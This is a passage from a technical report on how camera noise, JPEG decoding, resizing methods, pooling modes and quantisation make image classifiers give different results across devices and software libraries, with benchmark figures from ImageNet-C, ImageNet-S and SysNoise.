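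*How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) reports noise correlations between colour channels of 0.4 to 0.89, depending on the demosaicing method. In real photographs taken at an extremely high sensitivity setting, *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image* (2019) measured a correlation of about 0.002 in the raw data, 0.09 after conversion to PNG, a lossless format, and 0.5 in JPEG files. These figures vary too much to give a typical value, but noise is consistently more correlated in the finished pictures than in the raw data.

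Later steps change the noise further. Denoising usually averages similar or neighbouring pixels, which removes fine grain but can leave blotches several pixels wide. Sharpening exaggerates local differences, including those caused by noise. Clipping cuts off values beyond black and white, so noise in a nearly white area can only darken it. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) counts clipping and sharpening as new sources of noise. JPEG compression then rounds the strengths of wave patterns that each cover a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so a single rounding error spreads over 64 pixels.

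Classification software usually shrinks the photograph first, and many resizing methods average neighbouring pixels, which removes less noise when the noise is correlated. Averaging four pixels with independent noise halves the noise's standard deviation. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to $(1 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.625$ of its original value, so 79% of the standard deviation remains. Correlation between colours has a similar effect on brightness. When three channels have equal noise and a correlation of 0.89, their sum is 1.67 times as noisy as it would be if their noise were independent.

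Anyone who simulates camera noise therefore has to decide whether to add it to the raw data or to the finished picture. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) concludes that drawing each pixel's noise independently is adequate for raw data but not for finished pictures. The pattern of correlation between pixels may be fairly general, since *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) found it consistent across camera types and sensitivity settings, although the amount of noise in each pixel varied.

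### Simulated noise in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C adds its noise to finished pictures. It has fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, and three of them imitate Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value, shot noise draws each value from a Poisson distribution that depends on the pixel's brightness, and impulse noise replaces scattered values with extremes. The other twelve corruptions are types of blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions they will use for testing.

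Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures a classifier gets wrong at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, its corruption error and the mean over all fifteen types are

$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c.$$

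If AlexNet misclassifies 80% of pictures across the five severities of one corruption and another network misclassifies 64%, the second network scores 80, because its error rate is 80% of AlexNet's. A lower score is better, and the score is not the percentage of pictures that the network gets wrong.

In 2019 ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7, and its scores for the three kinds of noise were slightly worse, at 80 to 83. Its error rate on clean pictures was 45% lower than AlexNet's, but its mean corruption error was only 23% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each network's errors on clean pictures to measure only the additional damage from corruption. On this score, the ResNets were slightly worse than AlexNet.

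Those results are now out of date. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report 66.5 for ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a newer network. Their method favours early filters whose output changes little under corruption and trains with varied copies of them. It improved ConvNeXt's score to 50.7 but reduced its accuracy on clean pictures from 84.0% to 82.9%.

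Large encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can use, do better still. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C scores of 19.6 for the DINOv3 encoder, 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned pictures. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each encoder. The encoders' design doesn't explain the whole improvement, because they also learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains and received inputs of 448 or 512 pixels a side.

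Noise remains difficult for some widely used models. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, has an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C but only 13.0% to 14.4% on the three types of noise, according to *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Comparisons between benchmarks need care, because some newer ones use the same formula with a different reference. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for instance, averages over 49 corruptions and doesn't use AlexNet as its reference.

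The upper severities also go well beyond ordinary differences between cameras. *SwordBench* (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy dropped noticeably from severity 3 with Gaussian noise and from severity 4 with shot noise. It left out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

### One network on five phones

The five-phone experiment by Cidon and colleagues, whose overall result appears in the first section, was part of a wider study of where such disagreements arise. A Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola photographed a screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and apps on the phones synchronised each shot with it. The researchers repeated the sequence from five angles and ran every photograph through the same MobileNetV2 with fixed weights. They checked the labels by hand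 and accepted overlapping ones, such as "red wine" for a wine bottle.

A picture counted as unstable if the network labelled at least one version correctly and at least one clearly incorrectly. This definition leaves out changes from one wrong label to another, so it is stricter than the flip rate. It also depends on the number of versions, because each extra version is another chance for the labels to differ. Further experiments varied one stage at a time.

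| What differed | Versions compared | Unstable pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 5 | 14–17% | 59–64% |
| Software that developed the raw photograph | 2 | 14.11% | 49.96% and 54.75% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 9.66% | 53.9–55.2% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 7.6% | 54.0–54.5% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | 0.64% | – |

The percentages overlap and don't add up to the total for whole phones. Developing the raw photograph with just two different programs produced as much instability as using five different phones. Based on the two accuracy figures, about 9.5% of pictures were classified correctly only with ImageMagick, and 4.7% only with Adobe Photoshop. The instability in the last row has little to do with arithmetic, because two of the five phones decoded JPEG files differently and the instability disappeared when Cidon and colleagues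 used PNG files.

These results show how much instability each stage can cause, but it may cause more or less in actual phones. Phone makers don't give access to their full image processing, so Cidon and colleagues used the two desktop programs as stand-ins. They also took raw photographs on the iPhone and the Samsung and developed both sets with the same software. This reduced instability by only 11.5% on average, though it should have removed most of the disagreement between these phones if in-camera processing caused most of it. Cidon and colleagues suggest that a phone's "raw" file may already be partly processed. Differences in lenses, sensors and exposure may also explain part of the remaining instability.

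For most unstable pictures, the network gave its label a low probability whether the label was right or wrong, which fits the account of near ties in the first section. For a noticeable group, however, the probability was very high with one phone's photograph and low with another's.

### Natural corruption or implementation noise?

Sensor noise is partly natural corruption and partly implementation noise. Shot noise depends on the light in the scene, so it is closer to a natural corruption. Read noise, rounding and development software depend on the manufacturer's choices, so differences from these sources are implementation noise.

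*Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image* averaged 20 exposures of a still scene to obtain a clean reference. Averaging that many exposures reduces random noise by a factor of about 4.5, but it does not remove effects that recur in every exposure, such as a stuck pixel or the camera's edge sharpening.

The phone experiment suggests that, in good light, differences between cameras affect labels more than fresh sensor noise does. Even though the angle changed between shots, labels differed much less among photographs from one phone than among photographs from different phones. Fresh sensor noise can still flip a label, as it did with the water bottle.

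### Photographs at real camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested how well simulated corruptions represent the effects of varying a camera's settings. Their data set, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs of a screen showing 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. They switched the room lights on and off and varied the camera's ISO (sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture (the size of the lens opening). They also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure.

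ResNet-50 labelled 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. On the test photographs, its accuracy was 32.2% with automatic exposure, 50.2% on average over the 27 manual combinations, and 80.1% with the best of them. The accuracy of DINOv2-g, a much larger model, fell less, from 94.7% on the original pictures to 84.3% with automatic exposure. Turning the lights on or off while keeping the camera settings fixed changed the accuracy of some models by up to 18 percentage points.

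The poor result for automatic exposure may be specific to photographs of a screen. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs taken under six kinds of lighting. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these as photographs of printed pictures, which reflect the room's light instead of emitting their own. Averaged over twelve models, automatic exposure gave 34.2% accuracy on the prints, compared with 21.4% for the manual settings. On the screen photographs, automatic exposure did worse than the manual settings, with 59.8% compared with 65.6%.

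Both data sets include photographs that are far too dark or too bright, so these drops are much larger than switching between two ordinary phones would cause. The best setting depended on the network as well as the scene. Baek and colleagues' method, Lens, uses this by photographing a scene at several settings and keeping the version on which the network is most confident. It raised average accuracy on the prints from 34.2% to 59.8%. Some of the chosen photographs looked too dark or too bright to people.

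The first data set also shows a limit of training on digitally altered pictures, as the methods AugMix and DeepAugment do. When Baek and colleagues added these two methods to basic augmentation of ResNet-50, accuracy on a matching part of ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on real photographs instead, with only cropping, resizing and mirroring, raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8% and ImageNet-C accuracy from 51.0% to 51.8%. These photographs came from the same camera and studio as the test images, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

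Simulated noise added to a finished picture lacks several features of a real exposure. In a camera, noise enters before demosaicing, so later processing steps spread and reshape it. A longer exposure gathers more photons but also blurs movement, while a wider aperture lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A program that applies noise, blur and brightness changes separately doesn't reproduce these links.

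Another experiment by Cidon and colleagues shows that synthetic noise can still be useful in training. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on Samsung photographs, penalised it for responding differently to an altered copy, and then counted the pictures that were unstable between the Samsung and the iPhone. Fine-tuning without altered copies left 7.22% unstable. Gaussian noise reduced this to 5.12%, and real iPhone photographs of the same scenes reduced it to 3.91%, the best result. With a different form of the penalty, however, Gaussian noise did better than the iPhone photographs, leaving 4.82% unstable compared with 6.32%.

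### Camera traces in visual encoders

Camera differences also leave a recognisable pattern in a network's internal numbers. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They processed ImageNet pictures in different ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from each encoder's output alone. With encoders trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, the classifier picked the correct JPEG compression level out of six more than 80% of the time. The resizing method was harder to identify, but accuracy was still well above chance with the best encoders.

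To test for traces of the camera itself, researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, with the camera details stored in their files. People may photograph different subjects with different cameras, so the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture to hide its content. They also made sure that no photographer's work was in both the training and test sets. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Predictions based on the caption-trained encoders were right more than 20% of the time for every encoder, and more than 30% for some.

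These traces did little harm when they were unrelated to the subject. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when all the training pictures were processed differently from the test picture. In some encoders, it changed much more when processing was correlated with class. When every wrong class shared the test picture's processing and the correct class did not, these encoders tended to match the processing instead of the object. JPEG compression had the largest effect, and the resizing method had almost none. A shop could create a milder version of this problem by photographing its bags with one phone and its bottles with another.

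The researchers also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested whether each encoder could match a photograph from one device to its counterpart from the other. For one encoder, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85% when the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

These results bear on the geometry in the previous section. If a simple linear classifier can recover the compression level from an encoder's output, compression must shift that output in a consistent direction, unlike independent random noise. Encoders trained on heavily altered pictures carried weaker traces, and when Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-based model with and without such alterations, the traces were weaker with them. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues,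 2026) likewise reports that six large encoders from OpenAI and Meta were generally sensitive to everyday edits such as compression and brightness changes, and that fine-tuning made them more robust.

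## Decoding, resizing and layer options that differ between systems

Two systems that open the same image file can give a classifier different pixels, because programs decompress and resize images in different ways. A layer setting can also change the network's calculation without changing any weight.

The library or chip usually determines the decoding, resizing and layer options, and a team may switch libraries just for speed. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (Iglovikov and Kosarevsky, 2026) timed twelve Python decoders on a mix of camera originals and social-media copies. The fastest three delivered about 1.4 times as many pictures per second as Pillow, a common imaging library.

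### How one JPEG becomes different pixels

A JPEG file stores each 8 by 8 block of brightness or colour values as 64 rounded numbers, which give the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the block. A decoder multiplies these numbers by step sizes stored in the file, adds up the patterns, enlarges the colour information to full size and converts the result to red, green and blue. The JPEG standard does not require decoders to produce identical output, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out.

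Adding up the patterns is called the inverse cosine transform. If $F(k,l)$ is the strength of one pattern, the value at row $m$ and column $n$ of the block is

$$f[m,n] = \sum_{k=0}^{7}\sum_{l=0}^{7} \alpha(k)\,\alpha(l)\,F(k,l)\cos\frac{(2m+1)\pi k}{16}\cos\frac{(2n+1)\pi l}{16},$$

where $\alpha(0) = \sqrt{1/8}$ and every other $\alpha$ is $1/2$. Calculated directly, this takes 64 products for each of 64 values, or 4,096 per block. Fast versions handle the rows and columns separately and reuse intermediate results. One well-known version needs only five multiplications for a row of eight values, because it merges the others into the earlier multiplication by step sizes.

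All these versions would agree if the arithmetic were exact. But most of the cosines are irrational, so programs round them, and the fast version loses further accuracy if it stores the merged step sizes as whole numbers. One decoder might compute 127.496 and another 127.504, which round to 127 and 128 in the decoded image.

Enlarging the colour data can cause bigger differences. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so many JPEG files keep only one colour sample for every two pixels in a row. Suppose two neighbouring samples are 100 and 140. A decoder that copies each sample produces 100, 100, 140, 140. A smoother method mixes three quarters of the nearer sample with one quarter of the other and produces 100, 110, 130, 140. The two methods differ by ten levels at each of the middle pixels, but they agree in areas of even colour.

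Even versions of one library can differ in this way. According to its documentation, the widely used decoder libjpeg-turbo produces mostly the same output as version 6b of the older libjpeg. Its output does not match that of version 8 on files that store colour at reduced resolution, because version 8 scales the colour up differently.

NVIDIA's data-loading library, DALI, decodes JPEGs with libjpeg-turbo on the CPU and nvJPEG on the GPU. By default, nvJPEG upsamples the colour channels by a different method from libjpeg-turbo. If the GPU decoder can't handle a file, DALI uses the CPU decoder instead, so a single run can mix the two.

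The last step, colour conversion, adds rounding of its own. Many hardware decoders produce YUV, a television format with one brightness value (Y) and two colour values (U and V), while most networks expect red, green and blue. With $C = Y - 16$ and $E = V - 128$, *SysNoise* gives two formulas for the red value, one with decimals and one with whole numbers for speed:

$$R = \text{round}(1.164383\,C + 1.596027\,E), \qquad R = \left\lfloor \frac{298\,C + 409\,E + 128}{256} \right\rfloor.$$

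For a light grey pixel with $Y = 214$ and $V = 128$, the first formula gives 231 and the second gives 230. Converting from RGB to YUV and back also loses information. In this format Y has only 220 levels between black and white, so 36 of the 256 shades of grey return as a neighbouring shade. A compact variant called NV12 stores one pair of colour values for every four pixels.

### Resizing a row of six pixels

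Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, divides resizing into four steps. For each new pixel, the program finds the corresponding position in the original picture, gathers the pixels around it, weights them by distance, and adds up the weighted values. Libraries can differ at any of these steps.

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel. Bilinear resizing interpolates linearly between neighbours, so a position a fraction $t$ of the way from a pixel of value $p$ to one of value $q$ gets $(1-t)p + tq$. Doing this in both directions uses four pixels. Bicubic resizing uses a curve through four pixels in each direction, 16 in all. Halfway between two pixels, a common form of the curve gives the four neighbours weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. The negative weights keep edges crisp. The formula has an adjustable constant, and another common choice changes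 these weights to −3/32, 19/32, 19/32 and −3/32, so two systems that both use bicubic resizing can produce different pixel values.

The positions depend on how the software lines up the two pictures. When a row shrinks by a factor $a$, a centred grid puts new pixel $n$, counting from zero, at position

$$G_n = an + \frac{a-1}{2}$$

in the original, which makes the centres of the two rows coincide. Some software uses $G_n = an$ instead, which makes their first pixels coincide.

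The pixel row 10, 20, 80, 200, 210, 220 has an edge in the middle. When a system shrinks it to three pixels, the centred grid samples positions 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The second position is halfway between 80 and 200, so bilinear resizing gives 140. The other grid samples positions 0, 2 and 4, which fall on original pixels, so the second value is 80.

| Bilinear rule | Positions | New row |
|---|---|---|
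| Centred grid | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 15, 140, 215 |
| First pixels aligned | 0, 2, 4 | 10, 80, 210 |
| Centred grid, widened weights | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 24, 134, 213 |

The first two rules differ by 60 levels at the edge and by only 5 elsewhere.

The third rule adds antialiasing, which averages over more of the original so that fine detail does not turn into false patterns. To do this, the program stretches the range of the weights by the shrinking factor. The middle pixel then takes 12.5% of 20, 37.5% of 80, 37.5% of 200 and 12.5% of 210, which comes to 134. At the ends of the row, the program rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one.

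Antialiasing matters more as the reduction gets larger. When software shrinks a photograph from 3,000 pixels a side to 256, each new pixel covers about 137 original ones. Without antialiasing, bilinear resizing computes each new pixel from only four of them.

Libraries differ in how they handle antialiasing when they shrink an image. According to Shocher, Pillow widens its filter, and PyTorch does so if the user switches antialiasing on. OpenCV keeps the filter width fixed for bicubic resizing, and scikit-image blurs the image first. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) notes that antialiasing is optional in TensorFlow. Engineers who want matching results have to set these options explicitly. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) switched antialiasing off in TorchVision and DALI for a speed comparison of several libraries, but the libraries still differed in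 how they chose and rounded crops.

The result of nearest-neighbour resizing can depend on how a program breaks ties. On the centred grid, every position in the example lies exactly halfway between two pixels. If the original row alternates between black and white, a program that always picks the left pixel returns solid black, and one that always picks the right pixel returns solid white. Wang and colleagues, in their ImageNet-S paper, produced this effect by shrinking an artificial 6 by 6 pixel picture to 3 by 3, which came out entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. They also put the largest change from system noise at one step in pixel value, which is plausible for rounding in the cosine transform but far too low for resizing.

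### A pooling layer with an extra row

A pooling layer shrinks the grid of numbers inside a network, often by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If the grid is $W$ values wide, each window is $K$ wide, the layer adds $P$ padding values on each side, and the window moves $S$ places at a time, the new width is

$$O = \left\lfloor \frac{W - K + 2P}{S} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

The brackets mean rounding down, which engineers call floor mode. In ceiling mode the layer rounds up, so if the division leaves a remainder, the output has an extra row at the bottom and an extra column on the right.

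ResNet-50 has such a remainder. Its first layer turns a picture 224 pixels wide into a grid 112 wide, and its pooling layer has $K = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 2$. The fraction is 55.5, so the output is 56 wide in floor mode and 57 in ceiling mode. Later layers roughly halve the width three more times, to 28, 14 and 7 in floor mode or 29, 15 and 8 in ceiling mode. The network then averages over the whole final grid, which has 49 positions in floor mode and 64 in ceiling mode. If a network trained in floor mode runs in ceiling mode, its weights are the same, but almost a quarter of the average comes from positions that did not exist during training.

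Chip makers support different modes, according to *SysNoise*, so a network trained in one mode may have to run in the other. Networks without this kind of pooling layer don't have the problem.

### ImageNet-S

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S to measure decoding and resizing separately. They decoded ImageNet photographs with Pillow, OpenCV and the video program FFmpeg, and resized them with the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods of Pillow and OpenCV. They varied one step at a time and kept the other at Pillow's default. They stored the results as arrays of numbers, which avoided a second round of JPEG compression. Tang and colleagues later used a version with more resizing methods.

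The original study tested 13 networks. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50 and a half-width MobileNetV2, which has half as many channels per layer as the standard version.

| Step varied | Software | ResNet-50 | Half-width MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Pillow | 77.38 | 62.96 |
| Decoding | OpenCV | 77.40 | 62.94 |
| Decoding | FFmpeg | 77.41 | 62.98 |
| Decoding | DALI | 78.14 | 64.94 |
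| Resizing | Pillow nearest | 76.76 | 61.80 |
| Resizing | Pillow bilinear | 77.40 | 62.94 |
| Resizing | Pillow bicubic | 77.74 | 63.49 |
| Resizing | OpenCV nearest | 76.73 | 61.92 |
| Resizing | OpenCV bilinear | 78.00 | 63.82 |
| Resizing | OpenCV bicubic | 77.86 | 63.52 |

Decoding with Pillow, OpenCV or FFmpeg changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points on every network. Differences that small mean little, since the two Pillow bilinear entries for ResNet-50 should be identical but are 0.02 points apart. Pillow and OpenCV can both be built on libjpeg-turbo, which may explain their close agreement. The resizing method mattered more, with each network's best and worst methods differing by one to two points.

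DALI gave higher accuracy than the other three decoders, by 0.7 to 2.0 points, probably because the networks were trained on images prepared with DALI. The ImageNet-S paper describes them as trained with Pillow, but its DALI accuracies for all four MobileNetV2 networks match those in *SysNoise*, which shares authors with it and states that DALI prepared the training data. If so, only the DALI row shows accuracy with the software used in training. DALI probably also did the resizing in that row, so decoding may account for only part of the gap.

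Another experiment in the ImageNet-S paper avoids this uncertainty. Wang and colleagues trained several ResNet-50 networks, each with a single resizing method, and tested each network on all six methods. The network trained with Pillow's bilinear method reached 76.6% accuracy on pictures resized the same way, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method, 74.1% with OpenCV's bicubic and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour. The largest drop, 4.5 points, is more than twice the largest gap in the main results.

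The network trained with OpenCV's bilinear method was much less sensitive. Its accuracy was 76.7% on pictures resized the same way and never fell below 75.2% with other methods. Antialiasing may explain the difference. Pillow smooths a picture as it shrinks it, so training on Pillow's output exposes a network to little of the jagged detail that other methods leave.

In the same series of experiments, a ResNet-50 trained on Pillow-decoded pictures scored 76.4% with both Pillow and OpenCV but 75.3% with FFmpeg, although FFmpeg made no difference in the main comparison. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

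A mismatch can also raise accuracy. A network trained with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method gained 0.2 points when tested with Pillow's version. The largest gain looks suspicious. A network supposedly trained with OpenCV's bicubic method scored 74.8% when tested with that method and 76.5% with Pillow's bicubic. All six of its results are within 0.16 points of those for the network trained with Pillow's bicubic, so the researchers may have mixed up the training pictures.

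### SysNoise

*SysNoise* extended these tests to the whole process and divided it into three stages. Preprocessing covers decoding, resizing and colour conversion. Model inference covers pooling, the enlargement of grids inside the network, and number formats. Post-processing turns the network's output into a final answer and matters mainly for object detectors, which must calculate and round box coordinates.

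The researchers tested 26 ImageNet classifiers, as well as models for other tasks. They used four decoders, eleven resizing methods, a conversion to YUV and back, ceiling mode, and 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points for seven classifiers. For resizing, it gives the average loss, with the largest in brackets. MCUNet is a tiny network for microcontrollers. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with each other.

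| Network | Original accuracy | Decoding | Resizing | Colour | INT8 | Ceiling mode | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | 1.02 | 1.01 (2.05) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.12% | 1.39 | 1.48 (2.43) | 0.07 | 0.77 | – | 5.03 |
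| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 2.32 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 | 1.12 | – | 2.89 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 | 0.55 | – | 3.59 |

Changing the pooling setting reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than changing the decoder did, and more than changing the resizing method did on average. INT8 alone hardly reduced accuracy, and 16-bit numbers made no measurable difference. All the changes together reduced accuracy to 72.4%, below the 73.6% that the smaller ResNet-34 reached on the original system.

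The combined loss is not the sum of the separate losses. When the researchers introduced the changes one after another, ResNet-50 lost a further 0.71 points from resizing, less than the average loss from resizing alone, and 1.09 points from INT8, compared with 0.06 from INT8 alone. The effects of pixel changes may partly overlap, while coarse arithmetic may do more harm when the network's input is already unfamiliar. The researchers chose the most damaging variants, so the combined figures are close to a worst case.

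The decoding column probably overstates the effect of decoding. ResNet-50's average and largest decoding losses are both 0.98 points, so all three alternatives to DALI produced the same loss. The decoding losses of the MobileNetV2 networks also match the gaps in ImageNet-S between DALI and the other decoders, whose images all went through Pillow's bilinear resizing. The change from DALI's resizing to Pillow's could therefore account for some of the loss.

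Within a family, larger networks usually lost less accuracy. In the RegNetX family, the decoding loss fell from 1.63 points in the smallest network to 0.61 in the largest. ResNet-101 was one exception, with a combined loss of 4.50 points, more than ResNet-50's. MCUNet lost almost ten points in all, and a single resizing method could account for most of that. Design mattered as well as size. The largest MobileNetV2 is about as accurate as ResNet-50 but lost more than twice as much from resizing, 1.65 points on average. Swin networks lost very little from decoding but about a point from colour conversion, which hardly affected the convolutional networks.

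*SysNoise* also shows where the pixels differ. Differences from resizing and colour conversion often lie along the edges and corners of objects, as in the row of six pixels. Differences from decoding look irregular or gather around edges. Ceiling mode disturbs two bands along the bottom and right of the grid, where the extra row and column appear. INT8 errors show no obvious pattern.

### Decision flips from resizing

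ImageNet-S and *SysNoise* measure accuracy, so neither shows how many decisions flip. Shocher counted flips to test whether the number of resizing steps matters. He shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels a side, once in a single step and once in five steps with the same method, and compared the classifier's decisions on three crops of each. As a control, he added random noise to the single-step picture, with the same overall magnitude as the difference between the two versions. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped.

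| Resizing method | ResNet-18, five steps | ResNet-18, noise | MobileNetV3-Small, five steps | MobileNetV3-Small, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 37.6 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| scikit-image cubic | 34.0 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 55.1 |

Lanczos is sharper than bicubic and uses more pixels. Shocher also derived resizing rules from a model of a camera's optics. Under these rules, resizing in five steps is equivalent to resizing in one, and they produced no flips.

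The rates are high, but few systems shrink a picture in five steps, and the estimates are rough because they come from only 50 photographs. The pictures come from a collection made for research on sharpening images, and many may show no clear ImageNet object, which would make near ties more common. Shocher compared each library with itself, so the figures do not measure how often switching libraries would flip a decision.

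The comparison with noise is more informative because resizing errors depend on the picture's content, and such errors can in principle do more harm than random ones of the same size. Here they did no more harm, and often less, possibly because resizing mainly changes a picture's sharpness, which also varies among training photographs, whereas random noise adds grain that those photographs seldom contain.

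Shocher's two classifiers are small, older designs. The evidence for newer models is less direct, and includes the finding by Ramos and colleagues that resizing had a very small effect on the encoders they tested.

### Configuration errors

Implementation noise includes mistakes as well as differences between correct implementations. If a phone app uses nearest-neighbour resizing for a network trained with bilinear resizing, an engineer can usually fix this mistake by copying the original setting. The small differences between two correct JPEG decoders are harder to remove, especially when a decoder is built into a chip.

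Configuration errors can reduce accuracy more than rounding does. *MLModelScope* (2020), a study of how to evaluate models consistently, found that leaving out the central crop changed accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 points. *ML-EXray* (2021), which describes a tool for finding faults in deployed models, found that swapping the colour channels or scaling pixel values wrongly lowered object-detection scores by up to 4%, while using a different resizing function changed them by 0.1%.

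Changing a picture's proportions is another common error. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model that measures heads in ultrasound pictures from a cheap handheld probe. The average error was 49.45 mm when the researchers squeezed each picture into the required shape, and 16.59 mm when they added blank borders to preserve its proportions. The model underestimated the measurement in every squeezed picture, because a head compressed along one axis looks smaller. Since the model outputs a measurement instead of a class, the distortion increases the size of the error rather than changing a predicted class.

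Some severe faults are easy to reverse because they lose no information. *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) lists inverted image brightness as a fault that can arise when a model moves between systems. Changing the network's first convolution and the normalisation layer after it can compensate exactly for the inversion. Such changes cannot restore detail that a resizing method has skipped.

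## Quantisation: what happens when a network is stored in fewer bits

Rounding the pixels of a picture to 8 bits rarely changes a decision, as an earlier calculation showed. Rounding the network's own numbers is riskier, because one coarse grid may have to represent thousands of numbers of very different sizes. Engineers accept the risk because it saves a lot of memory and computation. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that moving from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for a network's numbers to a quarter and the computation needed to multiply matrices to a sixteenth.

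### Rounding and clipping

A quantiser replaces each number $x$ with a whole number $q$, using a step size $s$ and an offset $z$. A second formula turns $q$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$q = \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(x/s) + z\big), \qquad \hat x = s\,(q - z).$$

The clip function forces the result into the available range, such as 0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit integers. The offset $z$, or zero-point, is the stored value that represents zero. It must be an integer so that zero is stored exactly, which matters because networks contain many zeros. Some pad the edges of each layer's grid, and others come from ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. Symmetric quantisation sets $z = 0$ and usually uses the integers from −127 to 127.

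Rounding moves a value within the range by at most $s/2$. Clipping moves a value outside the range to the nearest end, and this error has no upper limit. A smaller step reduces rounding error but narrows the range, which makes clipping more likely.

If the largest absolute value in a group is 2.54, the symmetric grid has a step of $s = 2.54/127 = 0.02$, and no rounding error exceeds 0.01. If the grid must also cover an outlier of 25.4, the step grows to 0.2, and the rounding error on the other values can be up to ten times larger.

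| Original value | Step 0.02 | Step 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.347 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 1.234 | 1.24 | 1.2 |
| 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.6 |
| 25.4 | 2.54 (clipped) | 25.4 |

The larger step rounds any value below 0.1 to zero, while the smaller one reduces the outlier by 22.86. Which error is worse depends on how much the outlier affects the network's output.

### Scales, calibration and training

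Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If all the weights in one of a layer's sums share a step $s_w$ and all the activations share a step $s_x$, symmetric quantisation gives

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \approx s_w s_x \sum_i q_{w,i}\, q_{x,i}.$$

The sum on the right contains only integers. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) builds a complete scheme on this idea. No product exceeds 127 × 127 = 16,129, and a 32-bit total has room for about 133,000 products of that size, so the total is normally exact. Requantisation then rescales the total and rounds it to 8 bits for the next layer. Chips differ in how they do this last step, so one INT8 model can give different answers on different hardware, as Shin (2026) found in *Is INT8 Portable?*.

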